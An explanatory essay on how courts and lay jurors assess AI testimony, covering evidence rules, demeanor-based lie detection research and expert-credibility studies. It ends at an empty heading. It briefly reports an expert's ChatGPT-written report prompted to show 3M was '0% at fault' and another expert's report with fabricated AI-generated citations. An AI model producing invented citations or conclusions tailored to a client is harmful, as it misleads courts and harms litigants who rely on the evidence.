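# Can lay fact-finders judge the credibility of AI testimony in court?

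## How courts decide whom to believe, and where AI testimony comes in

In a trial, someone who did not see the events has to decide what happened. Lawyers call this person or group the fact-finder. In American courts it is often a jury, and in other cases a judge sits alone. In England, volunteer magistrates, who need no legal qualification, hear most criminal cases. Fact-finders are "lay" when they have no technical training in the matter under dispute. A juror who must decide whose DNA was on a knife, for example, usually knows no more genetics than anyone else. Fact-finders depend on what others report, so they have to judge the credibility of each source, meaning how far it deserves belief. Credibility includes both honesty and accuracy, since a sincere witness can still be wrong.

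Courts developed their methods for judging credibility around human witnesses. They now also receive conclusions from AI systems, such as that two photographs show the same face. "AI testimony" means output of this kind when a party offers it in court as proof of what it states, whether it comes through a person, in a document or from a system that speaks. The term has no precise boundary. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the US federal rules, has written a broad working definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set. Andrea Roth, who teaches evidence law at Berkeley, told the Berkeley Technology Law Journal podcast that she would rather avoid the term. She focuses instead on whether the source conveys information, unlike a gun found at a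 crime scene, but has no mind, unlike a witness. Both approaches cover chatbots as well as forensic software that laboratories have used for years.

### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

Under Rule 104 in the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), the official print of the rules for federal courts, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the fact-finder may hear it. In a jury trial, the jury then decides the evidence's weight, meaning how much to rely on it.

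The threshold for admitting most evidence is low. Rule 401 requires only that the evidence have some tendency to make a fact that matters more or less probable. The judge may exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403, but only when dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value. Even a judge who privately thinks a witness is lying will normally let the jury hear that witness. The drafters' notes in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) quote a scholar who called exclusion on the ground of disbelief "altogether atypical, extraordinary". A party who fails to keep evidence out can still attack its weight and credibility in front of the jury.

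Expert evidence is the exception, because the judge must assess its quality before the jury hears it. Under Rule 702, the party offering an expert's testimony must show that it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight and leaving them to the jury. This is one reason the rule was amended in 2023 to state the standard of proof. If nobody has tested an AI program, one judge may exclude its output, while another may admit it and leave the opposing party to point out the missing tests. If the output is admitted, protection against errors in it depends mostly on the jurors' own judgment.

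### The oath, the witness's manner and cross-examination

The *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, an early memorandum by the Advisory Committee on Evidence, which drafted the federal rules, divides the evaluation of a witness into perception, memory and narration. The fact-finder must consider whether the witness perceived the event, and how fully, whether the memory is intact or the witness has partly constructed it since, and whether the witness's words carry their ordinary meaning. Some writers add sincerity as a fourth item, though the drafters came to think it was an aspect of the other three. Anglo-American courts want witnesses to testify under oath, in the presence of the fact-finder and subject to cross-examination, both to encourage them to do well on these points and to expose them when they do badly.

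Witnesses must swear an oath or affirm that they will tell the truth before they testify. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the classic American treatise on evidence, said the oath adds "a stimulus to truthfulness" (quoted in the textbook section *§ 18.02 Oath Requirement*). It also exposes witnesses to perjury charges, which prosecutors can bring only against someone who took an oath or affirmed. These pressures encourage honesty and may make a witness more careful, but they do little to prevent honest mistakes. The drafters of the federal rules thought the oath "perhaps less effective than in an earlier time", though they saw no movement to drop it.

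Demeanor is how a witness behaves while testifying, including gaze, voice, posture and signs of nerves. The traditional belief is that it offers clues to whether the witness is telling the truth. Another reason the drafters gave for wanting witnesses in the room is that the setting can discourage lying. The occasion is solemn, a lie may end in public disgrace, and it may be harder to lie about people to their faces. The setting could have this effect even if jurors turned out to be bad at reading demeanor.

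Cross-examination is questioning by the opposing side. It tests a witness's accuracy as directly as their honesty, since the lawyer can ask how dark the street was, what the witness told the police that night and who is paying for the testimony. Wigmore called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", and American judges have repeated the phrase ever since. The advisory committee that drafted the Federal Rules of Evidence was more cautious, writing of "the belief, or perhaps hope" that cross-examination exposes defects of perception, memory and narration.

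The U.S. Supreme Court case *California v. Green* (1970) shows how the oath, cross-examination and the fact-finder's observation of the witness are meant to work together. Melvin Porter, aged 16, told a police officer that a man named Green had personally brought him a shopping bag of marijuana. A week later, at a preliminary hearing, Porter testified that Green had only shown him where to find the bag, hidden in some bushes. At the trial, before a judge sitting alone, he said he had taken LSD shortly before Green telephoned and could not remember how he got the drugs. The Supreme Court held that the trial court could use the earlier versions as proof without violating Green's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him, provided that Porter testified at the trial and faced full cross-examination. The Court's reasoning assumed a human witness throughout. Porter would have to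 affirm or disown his earlier words under penalty of perjury, defense counsel could ask him why his story had changed, and the fact-finder could watch him answer.

### Ordinary witnesses and experts

Most witnesses may testify only about what they perceived. Rule 602 requires personal knowledge, and Rule 701 limits an ordinary witness's opinions to those that are based on the witness's own perception and require no specialized knowledge. A bartender can say that a customer seemed drunk but cannot estimate the customer's blood alcohol from the number of empty glasses.

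An expert whom the court accepts as qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education may give an opinion on events he or she never saw. Rule 703 lets the expert base that opinion on information from others, including material that would not itself be admissible, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. Under Rule 705, the expert may usually state the conclusion without first setting out the underlying data, which the cross-examiner can then ask for. Lay fact-finders are therefore weighing a conclusion they could not have reached themselves. The same two rules also allow a program's output to enter a trial as part of a human expert's opinion, with little said about the program unless the opponent raises it.

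### Four routes for AI output

In the first route, a human expert relies on the system and testifies to an opinion. A DNA analyst, for example, runs a sample containing several people's DNA through software and tells the jury whether the defendant is likely to be among them. Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* counts such software among the tools now routine in criminal prosecutions. Rule 702 plainly applies here, and the court has somebody to swear in, watch and question. But that person may not be able to vouch for the software's result. In *People v. Hillary*, a murder case in upstate New York, two programs called STRmix and TrueAllele gave opposite results for the same DNA sample, as Roth recounted on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal podcast. An analyst who had run only one of them could have sincerely sworn to either result, depending on which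 program it was.

AI output can also reach court without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a witness who presents a facial-recognition match after having merely "pressed the button", with no idea how the system works. Under Rule 902(13), a proponent can also show that a record is genuine without a live witness if a qualified person certifies that it came from an electronic process that produces accurate results. It is unclear whether Rule 702 governs either arrangement, and the Committee drafted proposed Rule 707 to close that gap. Commenters disagreed about the draft's urgency. A few saw no problem yet to solve, but many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

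On the third route, the AI is harder to see because a human expert signs the report and defends it as his or her own work, even though a large language model (LLM), a system trained to predict text that answers questions in ordinary language, wrote much of it. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reported on litigation over an explosion at a Houston factory, Watson Grinding, that killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. The manufacturer 3M, one of the defendants, had hired an expert who used ChatGPT for significant portions of his report. Among other things, he asked the chatbot to show that 3M was "0% at fault". The plaintiffs said ChatGPT wrote more than 80 percent of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

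Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* describes another case from the same month. A federal judge in Washington disposed of an Army nurse's claim against a supplement maker after finding that a key expert had destroyed his own credibility with a report containing false, bot-generated citations. In both cases the damaging evidence was in writing, in the prompts in the first and the references in the second. An expert who kept no prompts and checked every citation would leave an opponent much less to find.

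The fourth route is a system that answers questions itself. For example, a chatbot that had analyzed the data from a car crash could answer questions from each side's lawyers in the witness box. Such sworn testimony remains hypothetical, though a recent Illinois hearing could be mistaken for an example. Wilkins (2026), in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*, describes how the plaintiff's lawyer in a disability case typed each of the judge's questions into a chatbot and read out the replies. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel told him to argue the case himself, and when he carried on, she changed her court's guidelines to forbid the practice. But the lawyer was presenting argument, which is not evidence, and nobody had offered the chatbot as a witness.

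### Why an AI system cannot now take the oath

No federal rule of evidence mentions AI witnesses, but the drafters worded the rule on who may testify with human beings in mind. Rule 601 makes "every person" competent to testify unless another rule provides otherwise, and "person" probably does not include software. A lawyer could argue that the word extends beyond human beings, because Rule 615 uses the narrower phrase "natural person" to separate human parties from companies. But a company, though legally a person, gives evidence through its officers and employees, and software lacks even a company's legal status.

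Rule 603 is harder for an AI system to satisfy. Before testifying, a witness must swear or affirm to tell the truth, in a form "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience". Any chatbot can produce the words of an oath, but to find the rule satisfied, a judge would have to accept that the system has a conscience. Even then, there would be no one for the threat of perjury charges to deter. Other rules also fit AI systems poorly. Rule 602 requires witnesses other than experts to have personal knowledge, and Rule 706 lets a court appoint its own expert only if that person consents.

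Rule-makers could change any of this. States already set some of the rules on who is competent to testify, because Rule 601 defers to state law in civil cases where state law governs the claim. It is less clear that swearing in a machine would achieve anything. Roth argues that the oath and physical presence mean very little for a machine, and cross-examination not much more, since a machine does not sweat and being in the courtroom does not make it more candid.

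Her chapter describes other ways a legal system can stop a fact-finder from drawing the wrong conclusion. It can exclude unreliable evidence, require testing before trial, let the parties challenge the evidence at trial, or require a certain amount or kind of proof for a verdict. Roth argues that American law relies almost entirely on the last two. Both leave the final assessment to the fact-finder. We therefore first need to establish whether fact-finders can tell good AI testimony from bad. If they cannot, we need to determine which safeguards make up for it.

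## Why a witness's manner is a poor guide to lying

American judges routinely tell jurors to watch how a witness behaves. The model jury instructions for the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states, have listed a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" and "manner of testifying" among the things to consider. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how much people learn from the demeanor of human speakers. Their results provide a baseline for AI testimony, because how much jurors lose when a source has no real demeanor depends on how much they learn from a human witness's demeanor.

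### How often people spot a lie

In the usual experiment, some volunteers lie and others tell the truth, for example about their opinions or something they have just witnessed. Other volunteers then watch recordings and say who was lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 published and unpublished reports, in which 24,483 people judged 4,435 speakers. Most of the people judging were college students, and they had no training or equipment and did not know the speakers. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 statements, usually half of them lies, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds.

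The judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the truthful statements but only about 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe people. Accuracy varied little between studies. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but many of the extreme results came from small samples, and Bond and DePaulo estimated that the true standard deviation between studies was only about 4.5 percentage points.

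People look better at detecting lies when the same data are measured on another scale. Judges rated truths as more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger effect than most that social psychologists study. So people do have some ability to detect lies, but it is too small to support a conclusion about one particular witness.

### What a verdict of "liar" is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a witness is lying, and the evidence is that an observer who watched the witness says the witness is lying.

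Observers correctly identify 47% of liars and 61% of truth-tellers, which means they wrongly judge 39% of truth-tellers to be lying. A liar is therefore about 1.2 times as likely as a truth-teller to be judged a liar (a likelihood ratio of 0.47/0.39).

Suppose a juror starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the witness is lying. Multiplying those 1-to-1 odds by 1.2 raises the chance to about 55%. Equivalently, among 100 liars and 100 truth-tellers, the observer accuses 47 liars and 39 truth-tellers, so 47 of the 86 accusations are correct. Bond and DePaulo also measured this directly in the studies where half the statements were lies, and found that 55.84% of "liar" verdicts were right.

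A juror who started with a 10% suspicion that a witness was lying, and then judged from the witness's manner that they were, would end at about 12%. Judging the witness truthful is no more informative, since it lowers a 50% suspicion to about 46%.

The likelihood ratio depends on both error rates. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* describes an experiment in which an AI system judging human speakers caught 85.8% of lies but recognized only 19.5% of truths. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 1.07, worse than the human figure.

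Overall accuracy also depends on how many people are lying. Bond and DePaulo estimated that observers would be right about 60% of the time where almost nobody lied and 48% where almost everybody did. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) revisits their data to address this problem, since nearly all the experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies. The likelihood ratio does not depend on the share of liars, as long as observers do not become more suspicious when lies are common. Nobody knows what share of trial witnesses lie, so the ratio is more useful to a court than overall accuracy.

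### Wrong cues or faint cues

One explanation for these results is that people look for the wrong cues. When researchers surveyed people in 58 countries about how to spot a liar, avoiding eye contact was the most common answer in 51 of them. But *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates covering 158 possible cues and found that many behaviors, including gaze and fidgeting, had little or no connection with lying. Liars tended to sound tenser and to tell less detailed and less plausible stories, though these differences were mostly small. If this explanation is right, teaching people which cues are linked to lying should help.

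Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested this explanation by looking at which cues observers respond to, which may differ from the ones they report. Across 153 samples of speakers, eye contact correlated only weakly with observers' verdicts (−0.15, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Seeming incompetent had the strongest correlation, at 0.59.

They then split accuracy into three parts, using a method called the lens model:

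accuracy = (how well behavior predicts lying) × (how well behavior predicts the observer's verdict) × (how closely those two sets of predictions match)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The last number is high, which means that observers mostly give weight to the right behaviors in roughly the right proportions. Their accuracy is limited mainly by the first number. Even an observer who combined the available cues perfectly and consistently would reach a correlation of only 0.36 with the truth. The equivalent number averages 0.80 in lens-model studies of other kinds of judgment.

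The 0.93 may be too high. Hartwig and Bond could not measure it directly, so they calculated it from the other three numbers, assuming that the errors in the two sets of predictions were unrelated. When they allowed for the modest relationship that researchers have found in other fields, the estimate fell to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even at those lower values, the main problem is still that the cues are faint.

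*Remote Testimonial Fact-Finding* (2023), a research review for courts considering online trials, takes the older view that people rely on the wrong cues. But it also describes an experiment where teaching people somewhat better cues did not improve their accuracy, which fits Hartwig and Bond's account better. In *I Told You So!*, an experiment with 246 participants, people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were better at recognizing truths but not lies.

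Observers' one clear mistake is to read too much into behavior. Across 57 cues, the average link with observers' verdicts was nearly three times as strong as the average link with actual lying. How competent a speaker seemed swayed observers more than any other cue, but it had almost no relationship with lying in the few small studies of that link.

Even the weak cues may be weaker than reported. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), the psychologist Timothy Luke used simulations to show that small studies and selective publication could have greatly inflated many of the reported effects. Even if no cue worked, a slight preference for publishing positive results would produce a literature much like the current one. This criticism applies less to the 54% figure, since Bond and DePaulo found almost the same accuracy in published and unpublished studies.

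A real average difference between liars and truth-tellers may also be of little use in judging an individual. Liars' voices tend to be higher-pitched, as Hartwig and Bond note from the 2003 data, but the difference is small and the two groups overlap, so a high voice alone cannot show that a particular speaker is lying.

### Do the laboratory results carry over to trials?

Some lawyers doubt that any of this applies to juries. One legal scholar wrote in 1997 that "lie detecting is what our juries do best". The lawyers have reason to doubt it, because a college student lying for under a minute is in a very different situation from a defendant on the witness stand.

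Experiments suggest that lies are at most slightly easier to detect when the speaker is motivated to be believed, as a person facing prison would be. DePaulo and colleagues found stronger cues to lying when speakers had a reason to succeed. In experiments that varied motivation, observers were slightly better at separating the lies of motivated speakers from their truths, by about 0.17 standard deviations. But across the whole literature, Bond and DePaulo found accuracy of about 53% to 54% with or without motivation. Motivation had more effect on how honest people looked. Observers who saw speakers without hearing them believed 54% of unmotivated speakers and 47% of motivated ones. An innocent defendant, who has every reason to be nervous, could therefore look less honest.

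The incentives in most of these studies were still mild. The stakes were much higher for the 78 people studied in *Cry Me a River* (ten Brinke and Porter, 2012), who had pleaded on television for the return of a missing relative. About half were lying, and investigators later found that they had killed the relative. The researchers coded the footage frame by frame and found that a combination of four signs (a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language) separated the liars from the others with 90% accuracy.

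This apparently strong evidence that serious lies are visible was weakened when ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues (2025) tested the same signs on new cases in a preregistered study, *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception*. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, some of the signs appeared again, but together they did no better than chance. Jurors see a witness only once and at normal speed, so they have less information than those coders did.

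Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals who deal with liars were no better than other people at telling lies from truth in the 20 direct comparisons that Bond and DePaulo collected. Across the wider literature, these professionals were somewhat more suspicious. Having a judge decide a case instead of a jury would therefore not obviously make credibility judgments more accurate.

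Witnesses can testify for hours, which lets jurors learn how they normally talk and probably helps them spot lies a little better. Observers who had seen a speaker beforehand were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. Longer exposure might help more, though it also seems to make people more trusting. An experiment with short clips cannot rule out a larger benefit from two days of testimony.

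**Outside information.** Laboratory experiments deliberately exclude most of the information people use to catch lies in ordinary life. Masip (2019) discusses the argument that this makes the experiments a poor model of real lie detection, and Bond and DePaulo accept much of it. When researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie, they had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or somebody else. They rarely mentioned the liar's behavior at the time.

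This objection is right about trials, which are full of documents and other witnesses, so jurors as a whole may do considerably better than 54%. But that would not make demeanor a better guide to lying, since the improvement would come from comparing a witness's words with other evidence. In *California v. Green*, for example, the lawyers' most useful evidence was the conflict between Porter's successive accounts, which anyone could have seen in a transcript.

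A skilled lawyer can try to question witnesses in ways that make liars and truth-tellers respond differently. Hartwig and Bond's results suggest that this is more promising than teaching observers what to look for. The simplest method is to ask for details that can be checked, because a phone record, for example, may then contradict a false answer.

Other techniques aim to make lying harder, such as asking for the story in reverse order. The value of this technique is not settled. Brimbal, Jones and Quinby (2025), in *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?*, reran and extended two earlier experiments to test whether it produces more cues to deceit.

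Another proposal is to judge a statement only by how detailed it is, but the evidence for this is also uneven. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, rechecked two of the original studies and confirmed the accuracy result in only one.

Deliberating as a group may not help jurors detect lies. *Remote Testimonial Fact-Finding* describes a 2015 study in which groups outperformed individuals at detecting lies, but the benefit came from groups whose members already knew one another. Groups of strangers did no better than individuals, and courts normally choose jurors who are strangers.

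Adding observers is unlikely to help much, because jurors watching the same witness tend to make the same errors. If twelve jurors' errors were independent, a unanimous verdict of "liar" would have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to the twelfth power, or about 9, which would raise a 50% suspicion to 90%. A later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, reported in Science News' *Lie defectives*, found that some people look honest or dishonest whatever they say. Observers believed credible-looking liars more often than truth-tellers who looked less credible. Jurors who share that kind of error may only become surer of it by talking it over.

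### Testimony by video

*Remote Testimonial Fact-Finding* found no evidence that jurors are worse at judging witnesses over a video link, as they should be if demeanor were valuable. In the research it reviews, people's accuracy is only slightly above chance, both in person and on a screen. A 1998 study of child witnesses, for instance, found that observers were equally able to tell accurate from mistaken testimony in both settings.

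Observers detect lies with about 50.5% accuracy from a picture without sound, 53% from sound alone and 54% from both. Bond and DePaulo call the silent picture "video", which can make older studies confusing. In experiments that compared them directly, written transcripts did about as well as sound and picture together. The little that observers learn therefore seems to come mainly from what people say and perhaps how they sound, while their faces and bodies add very little.

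Talking directly with a speaker does not clearly help people detect lies either. In experiments, people who took part in the conversation were not significantly more accurate than outside observers, though they were more inclined to believe the speaker.

Jurors are not very accurate at spotting lies even in a courtroom, so watching a witness on a screen can't reduce their accuracy much. This doesn't prove that a remote trial is as fair as one in a courtroom. A screen might also change how much sympathy jurors feel for a defendant, and there is less evidence about that.

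### What demeanor could mean for a machine

Most of this research concerns lies, but many witnesses whose testimony is false believe it. Demeanor should help even less with them, since an honest person who misremembers a face has nothing to hide. An early review cited in *Remote Testimonial Fact-Finding* concluded that fact-finders seem even worse at judging accuracy than at judging honesty. A 2007 review of eyewitness research also found that people could not tell accurate eyewitnesses from inaccurate ones. This matters for AI testimony because a machine's wrong answer usually resembles an honest mistake more than a lie.

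People look to demeanor because a liar knows the truth, has to hide it and may be afraid of getting caught, and some of this strain is supposed to show. The experiments suggest that very little does. With an AI system, there is no reason to expect any such strain to show, so its manner is not a cue to honesty. A synthetic voice sounds the way it does because of its training and settings, and an operator could have the same false answer read out in a calm voice or a hesitant one.

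A developer could try to build a useful cue by making a speaking system hesitate whenever it estimated a low chance of being right. But the court would need test results showing that the system hesitated at the right times, because jurors could not learn this by watching it.

Jurors will often see only a printed score, or a human expert presenting one, rather than the machine itself. Watching the expert tells them at most whether the expert is sincere. In *Hillary*, that could not have shown which of the two DNA programs was right.

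Jurors who can't use demeanor lose little information. If its likelihood ratio is 1.2, demeanor shifts a juror who began at 50% by only about five percentage points. Losing the cue may even help, because prejudice can affect how jurors interpret demeanor. *Remote Testimonial Fact-Finding* describes research in which observers labeled women as liars more often than men who lied equally often, and white participants were quicker to choose "liar" for Black speakers than for white ones.

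But manner strongly affects people even when it carries little information. If a system speaks, jurors will hear its tone and pauses and may respond to them as they would to a person's. A human liar can only partly control these signals, whereas a company could test several voices on mock jurors and bring the most convincing one to court. Close attention might not protect jurors much, since *As good as chance*, a review of 56 papers, found that people detect deepfakes (AI-generated media that imitate real recordings) at about chance level. The safest course may be to give jurors the machine's output in plain text.

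Plain text would not solve everything, because a lack of detail, one of the better verbal cues to lying, is less useful for judging machines. BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* describes a survey of deception researchers in which 72% agreed that liars give fewer details than truth-tellers. Inventing details takes a person effort and creates more chances to be caught. A large language model can produce them easily, and its citation to an article that does not exist can still include an author, a volume and a page number.

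## How confidence, looks and fluency move jurors toward an expert

Most jurors cannot check whether an expert's method works or whether the expert applied it properly, but they can notice how sure and pleasant the expert seems, how easy the explanation is to follow and how many degrees the expert has. Psychologists have measured how much these things sway people, mostly in studies of mock jurors, research participants who read or watch a simulated case and give a verdict or ratings.

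### Two routes to persuasion

Much of this research draws on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. It describes a central and a peripheral route for processing a message. On the central route, people weigh the content, such as the evidence and reasoning. On the peripheral route, they rely on surface cues, such as the speaker's title or manner. People can do both at once, though one usually dominates. Weighing content takes effort, and people are more likely to do it when they can follow the argument and care about the answer.

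*The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* (Cain and Smith, 2025) lists conditions that make people more likely to rely on surface cues: they cannot understand the content, hear a lot of jargon, have no strong attitude toward the issue, or have no personal stake in it. Technical testimony often meets the first two conditions. Courts help create the other two by trying to choose jurors who have no stake in the case and have not made up their minds. Jurors also get few chances to ask the expert questions, so a juror who stops following the testimony early may never catch up.

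Relying on surface cues can be sensible. Most patients choose a surgeon partly by reputation, because they cannot judge the surgery. But jurors may be misled if they rely on a cue that has little to do with whether the expert is right.

### What the Witness Credibility Scale measures

Researchers often measure an expert's credibility with the Witness Credibility Scale, which Brodsky, Griffin and Cramer published in 2010. People rate the witness from 1 to 10 on 20 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "unkind" and "kind" or "shaken" and "poised". Five pairs measure each of four factors: likeability, confidence, knowledge and trustworthiness. According to *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021), the four factors account for about 70% of the variance in credibility ratings, and likeability alone for about 7%.

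A juror's scores for a witness on the four factors predict fairly well how credible that juror finds the witness. The 70% figure does not measure whether the witness is accurate.

People also probably do not judge four separate qualities. *You Understand, So I Understand* (Jones and Haga, 2025) used three of the four subscales with 396 people who read about a forensic evaluator, and the scores for trustworthiness and knowledge correlated at 0.90. People may form one general impression of an expert and then fill in most of the scale to match it.

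### Confidence

For *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality* (2009), Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster filmed an expert testifying with low, medium or high confidence. Three hundred undergraduates each watched one version, according to Florida Tech's *Expert Witness & Credibility*. They rated the expert most credible at medium confidence and least credible at low confidence. PsychiatryOnline contrasts this with another study, in which lawyers and judges preferred highly confident experts. If both results hold generally, lawyers may be choosing experts who sound more confident than is best for their case.

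An expert's stated certainty had a much larger effect in *Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016), a report for the US Department of Justice on three experiments. In one experiment, 222 people online and 308 in person judged a case that depended on a bite mark or a fingerprint. Individual jurors were over three times as likely to vote guilty when the expert said the defendant was definitely the source as when the expert said the evidence was "consistent" with the defendant.

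These results are compatible, because Cramer and colleagues varied the expert's manner while Schweitzer varied the claim. "Consistent with" means that someone else could have left the mark, so even jurors who trusted both experts equally should convict more often after hearing "definitely". The threefold difference therefore overstates the effect of confidence alone. The difference is still worrying, because an expert can choose the stronger wording without stronger evidence. Schweitzer also describes research on civil cases in which people who saw the expert's underlying probabilities were reluctant to find a defendant liable. They became far more willing when the expert stated the conclusion outright, although the expert knew nothing more than they did.

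People find a confident witness less credible when they can see that the confidence was misplaced. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with college students. According to the British Psychological Society, the students compared a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident, and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, the students found the unconfident one more credible.

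The researchers' explanation is that people care about calibration, the match between how confident a source sounds and how often it is right. Without other information, people assume that confidence is justified. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that evidence about a witness's calibration overrode both confidence alone and accuracy alone. Adults seem to have learned to consider calibration, since *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that five- and six-year-olds judged sources by confidence and accuracy but not by calibration.

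Jurors can rarely use this skill on an expert. The students could see that the witness had been confident and wrong, but at trial the parties usually still dispute whether the expert is wrong, and jurors have not seen how confident the expert sounded in earlier cases where the testimony proved wrong.

When experts admit that mistakes happen in their field, the effect on jurors is unpredictable. In another of Schweitzer's experiments, with 241 people online and 250 in person, this admission weakened bite-mark evidence and somewhat strengthened fingerprint evidence. Schweitzer thinks jurors' existing beliefs about the two techniques explain the difference.

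### Likeability and looks

A likeable expert comes across as friendly, respectful and modest. Younan and Martire describe earlier experiments in which participants found likeable experts more credible, but the likeable experts there also admitted more uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty is a sign of better evidence as well as of modesty, so participants may have been responding to the quality of the evidence or to the expert's modesty.

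Younan and Martire therefore varied likeability and the quality of the evidence separately. Their 456 participants considered a psychologist's testimony that a convicted murderer would probably be violent again, then chose between a death sentence and life in prison. In the high-quality version, a specialist with a record of 90% to 94% accuracy had interviewed the murderer for 15 hours. In the low-quality version, a non-specialist whose accuracy had never been tested had interviewed him for 30 minutes.

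In the first study, 218 people read transcripts and rated how persuasive the expert was out of 100. Better evidence added about 23 points, and a likeable manner added about 13. The second study, with 238 people, added a neutral version without the friendly or unfriendly remarks. The dislikeable expert scored about 12 points lower than the neutral one, but the likeable expert scored no higher. This suggests that arrogance makes an expert less persuasive but charm helps very little, perhaps because people assume that an expert is pleasant until they learn otherwise. The comparison is flawed because the neutral group read testimony that the other groups watched on video.

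In the second study, arrogance lowered an expert's score about as much as poor evidence did. A dislikeable expert with good evidence scored 69, and a likeable expert with poor evidence scored 67. But likeability had no significant effect on the sentences people chose. The groups contained only 37 to 57 people each, so the studies could have missed a moderate effect.

There is much less evidence about the effect of an expert's physical attractiveness. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), 136 undergraduates watched a five-minute video of a male or female forensic psychologist. The researchers had tried to match the two for looks, but the students rated the woman 5.0 out of 10 for attractiveness and the man 4.3. These ratings had a modest relationship with the students' other judgments, taken together. The study can't show how much good looks help an expert, if at all, because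 the researchers did not set out to vary attractiveness, and students who warmed to an expert may have rated him or her as better-looking for that reason.

### Fluency

Fluency is how smoothly someone delivers a statement and how easily listeners take it in. It can be a fair cue, because a muddled argument is harder to follow than a logical one. But Bild, Redman and colleagues explain in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* that people notice the difficulty without noticing its source, so they may blame the speaker when the cause is a bad microphone.

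Bild and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 593 people in total. The first used recordings of two boys, aged 10 and 11, describing a trip to the movies and a visit to the doctor. Each participant heard one boy clearly and the other with an added echo, and rated the boy with the echo as less credible, reliable and trustworthy, by 0.32 standard deviations. In the second experiment, the echo also made people worse at distinguishing what a boy had said from what he had not, by 0.44 standard deviations.

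The third experiment was closer to a trial. Participants read about a driver who had hit a child outside a school, then heard a prosecution witness and a defense witness disagree about how far away the car had been when the child ran out. One recording was clear and the other had an echo. Participants rated the witness in the clear recording 0.55 standard deviations higher and moved their judgments of the driver's guilt toward that witness's account. The analysis included only the 118 people, out of 205, who could correctly report both distances, so the effect was not simply due to people failing to hear the key fact.

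These were eyewitnesses, but the effect probably extends to experts. Bild and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people thought less of a conference talk with a slight echo, and judged scientists less competent when their radio interviews had background noise.

Technical language, like an echo, makes testimony harder to follow, but it can also sound like expertise, and it does not reliably hurt the speaker. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reviews the few studies that varied the complexity of an expert's language and finds no consistent advantage for simpler testimony. In some studies, mock jurors preferred jargon from high-status speakers. Other research suggests that jurors rely more on an expert's credentials as the science gets more complex, as the two-route account predicts.

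### Credentials and experience

Koehler, Saks and colleagues (2016), in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, compared the examiner's background with the more useful question of whether anyone had scientifically tested the examiner's method. Schweitzer, one of the researchers, reports that 441 people took part online and 318 in person. Most of the in-person group were jurors a Phoenix court had excused from service. They watched a filmed trial of 35 to 40 minutes, then deliberated in groups of six to eight.

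The examiner's experience had a large and consistent effect on how strong the evidence seemed, even though the match was identical. The sophistication of the technology had no effect. Scientific testing made some difference online, but none overall in the more realistic trial. Experience did not directly change verdicts, although jurors' views of the forensic evidence were the main predictor of how they decided.

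Other studies have found that credentials matter less. Cain and Smith gave 425 people the same testimony in support of an insanity defense. For half of them, the witness had a doctorate and more than 20 years of experience, and had done about 4,000 assessments. For the rest, the witness had a master's degree and two years of experience, and had done about 100. Credibility averaged 152 out of 200 for the first witness and 149 for the second, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

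Participants were slightly more willing to accept the insanity defense when the less qualified witness supported it. Cain and Smith suggest that the more qualified witness's long record in court may have made that witness look like a "hired gun", an expert who says what the paying side wants. But the result may be due to chance, because it was significant only on a one-sided test and went in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted.

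The kind of expertise may explain some of the disagreement. When someone compares bite marks by eye, the result depends on that person's skill, so jurors have a reason to ask how much practice the person has had. In Cain and Smith's study, the testimony lasted about 45 seconds, and people's existing attitudes toward the insanity defense predicted their decisions much better than anything about the witness.

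### How much the content matters

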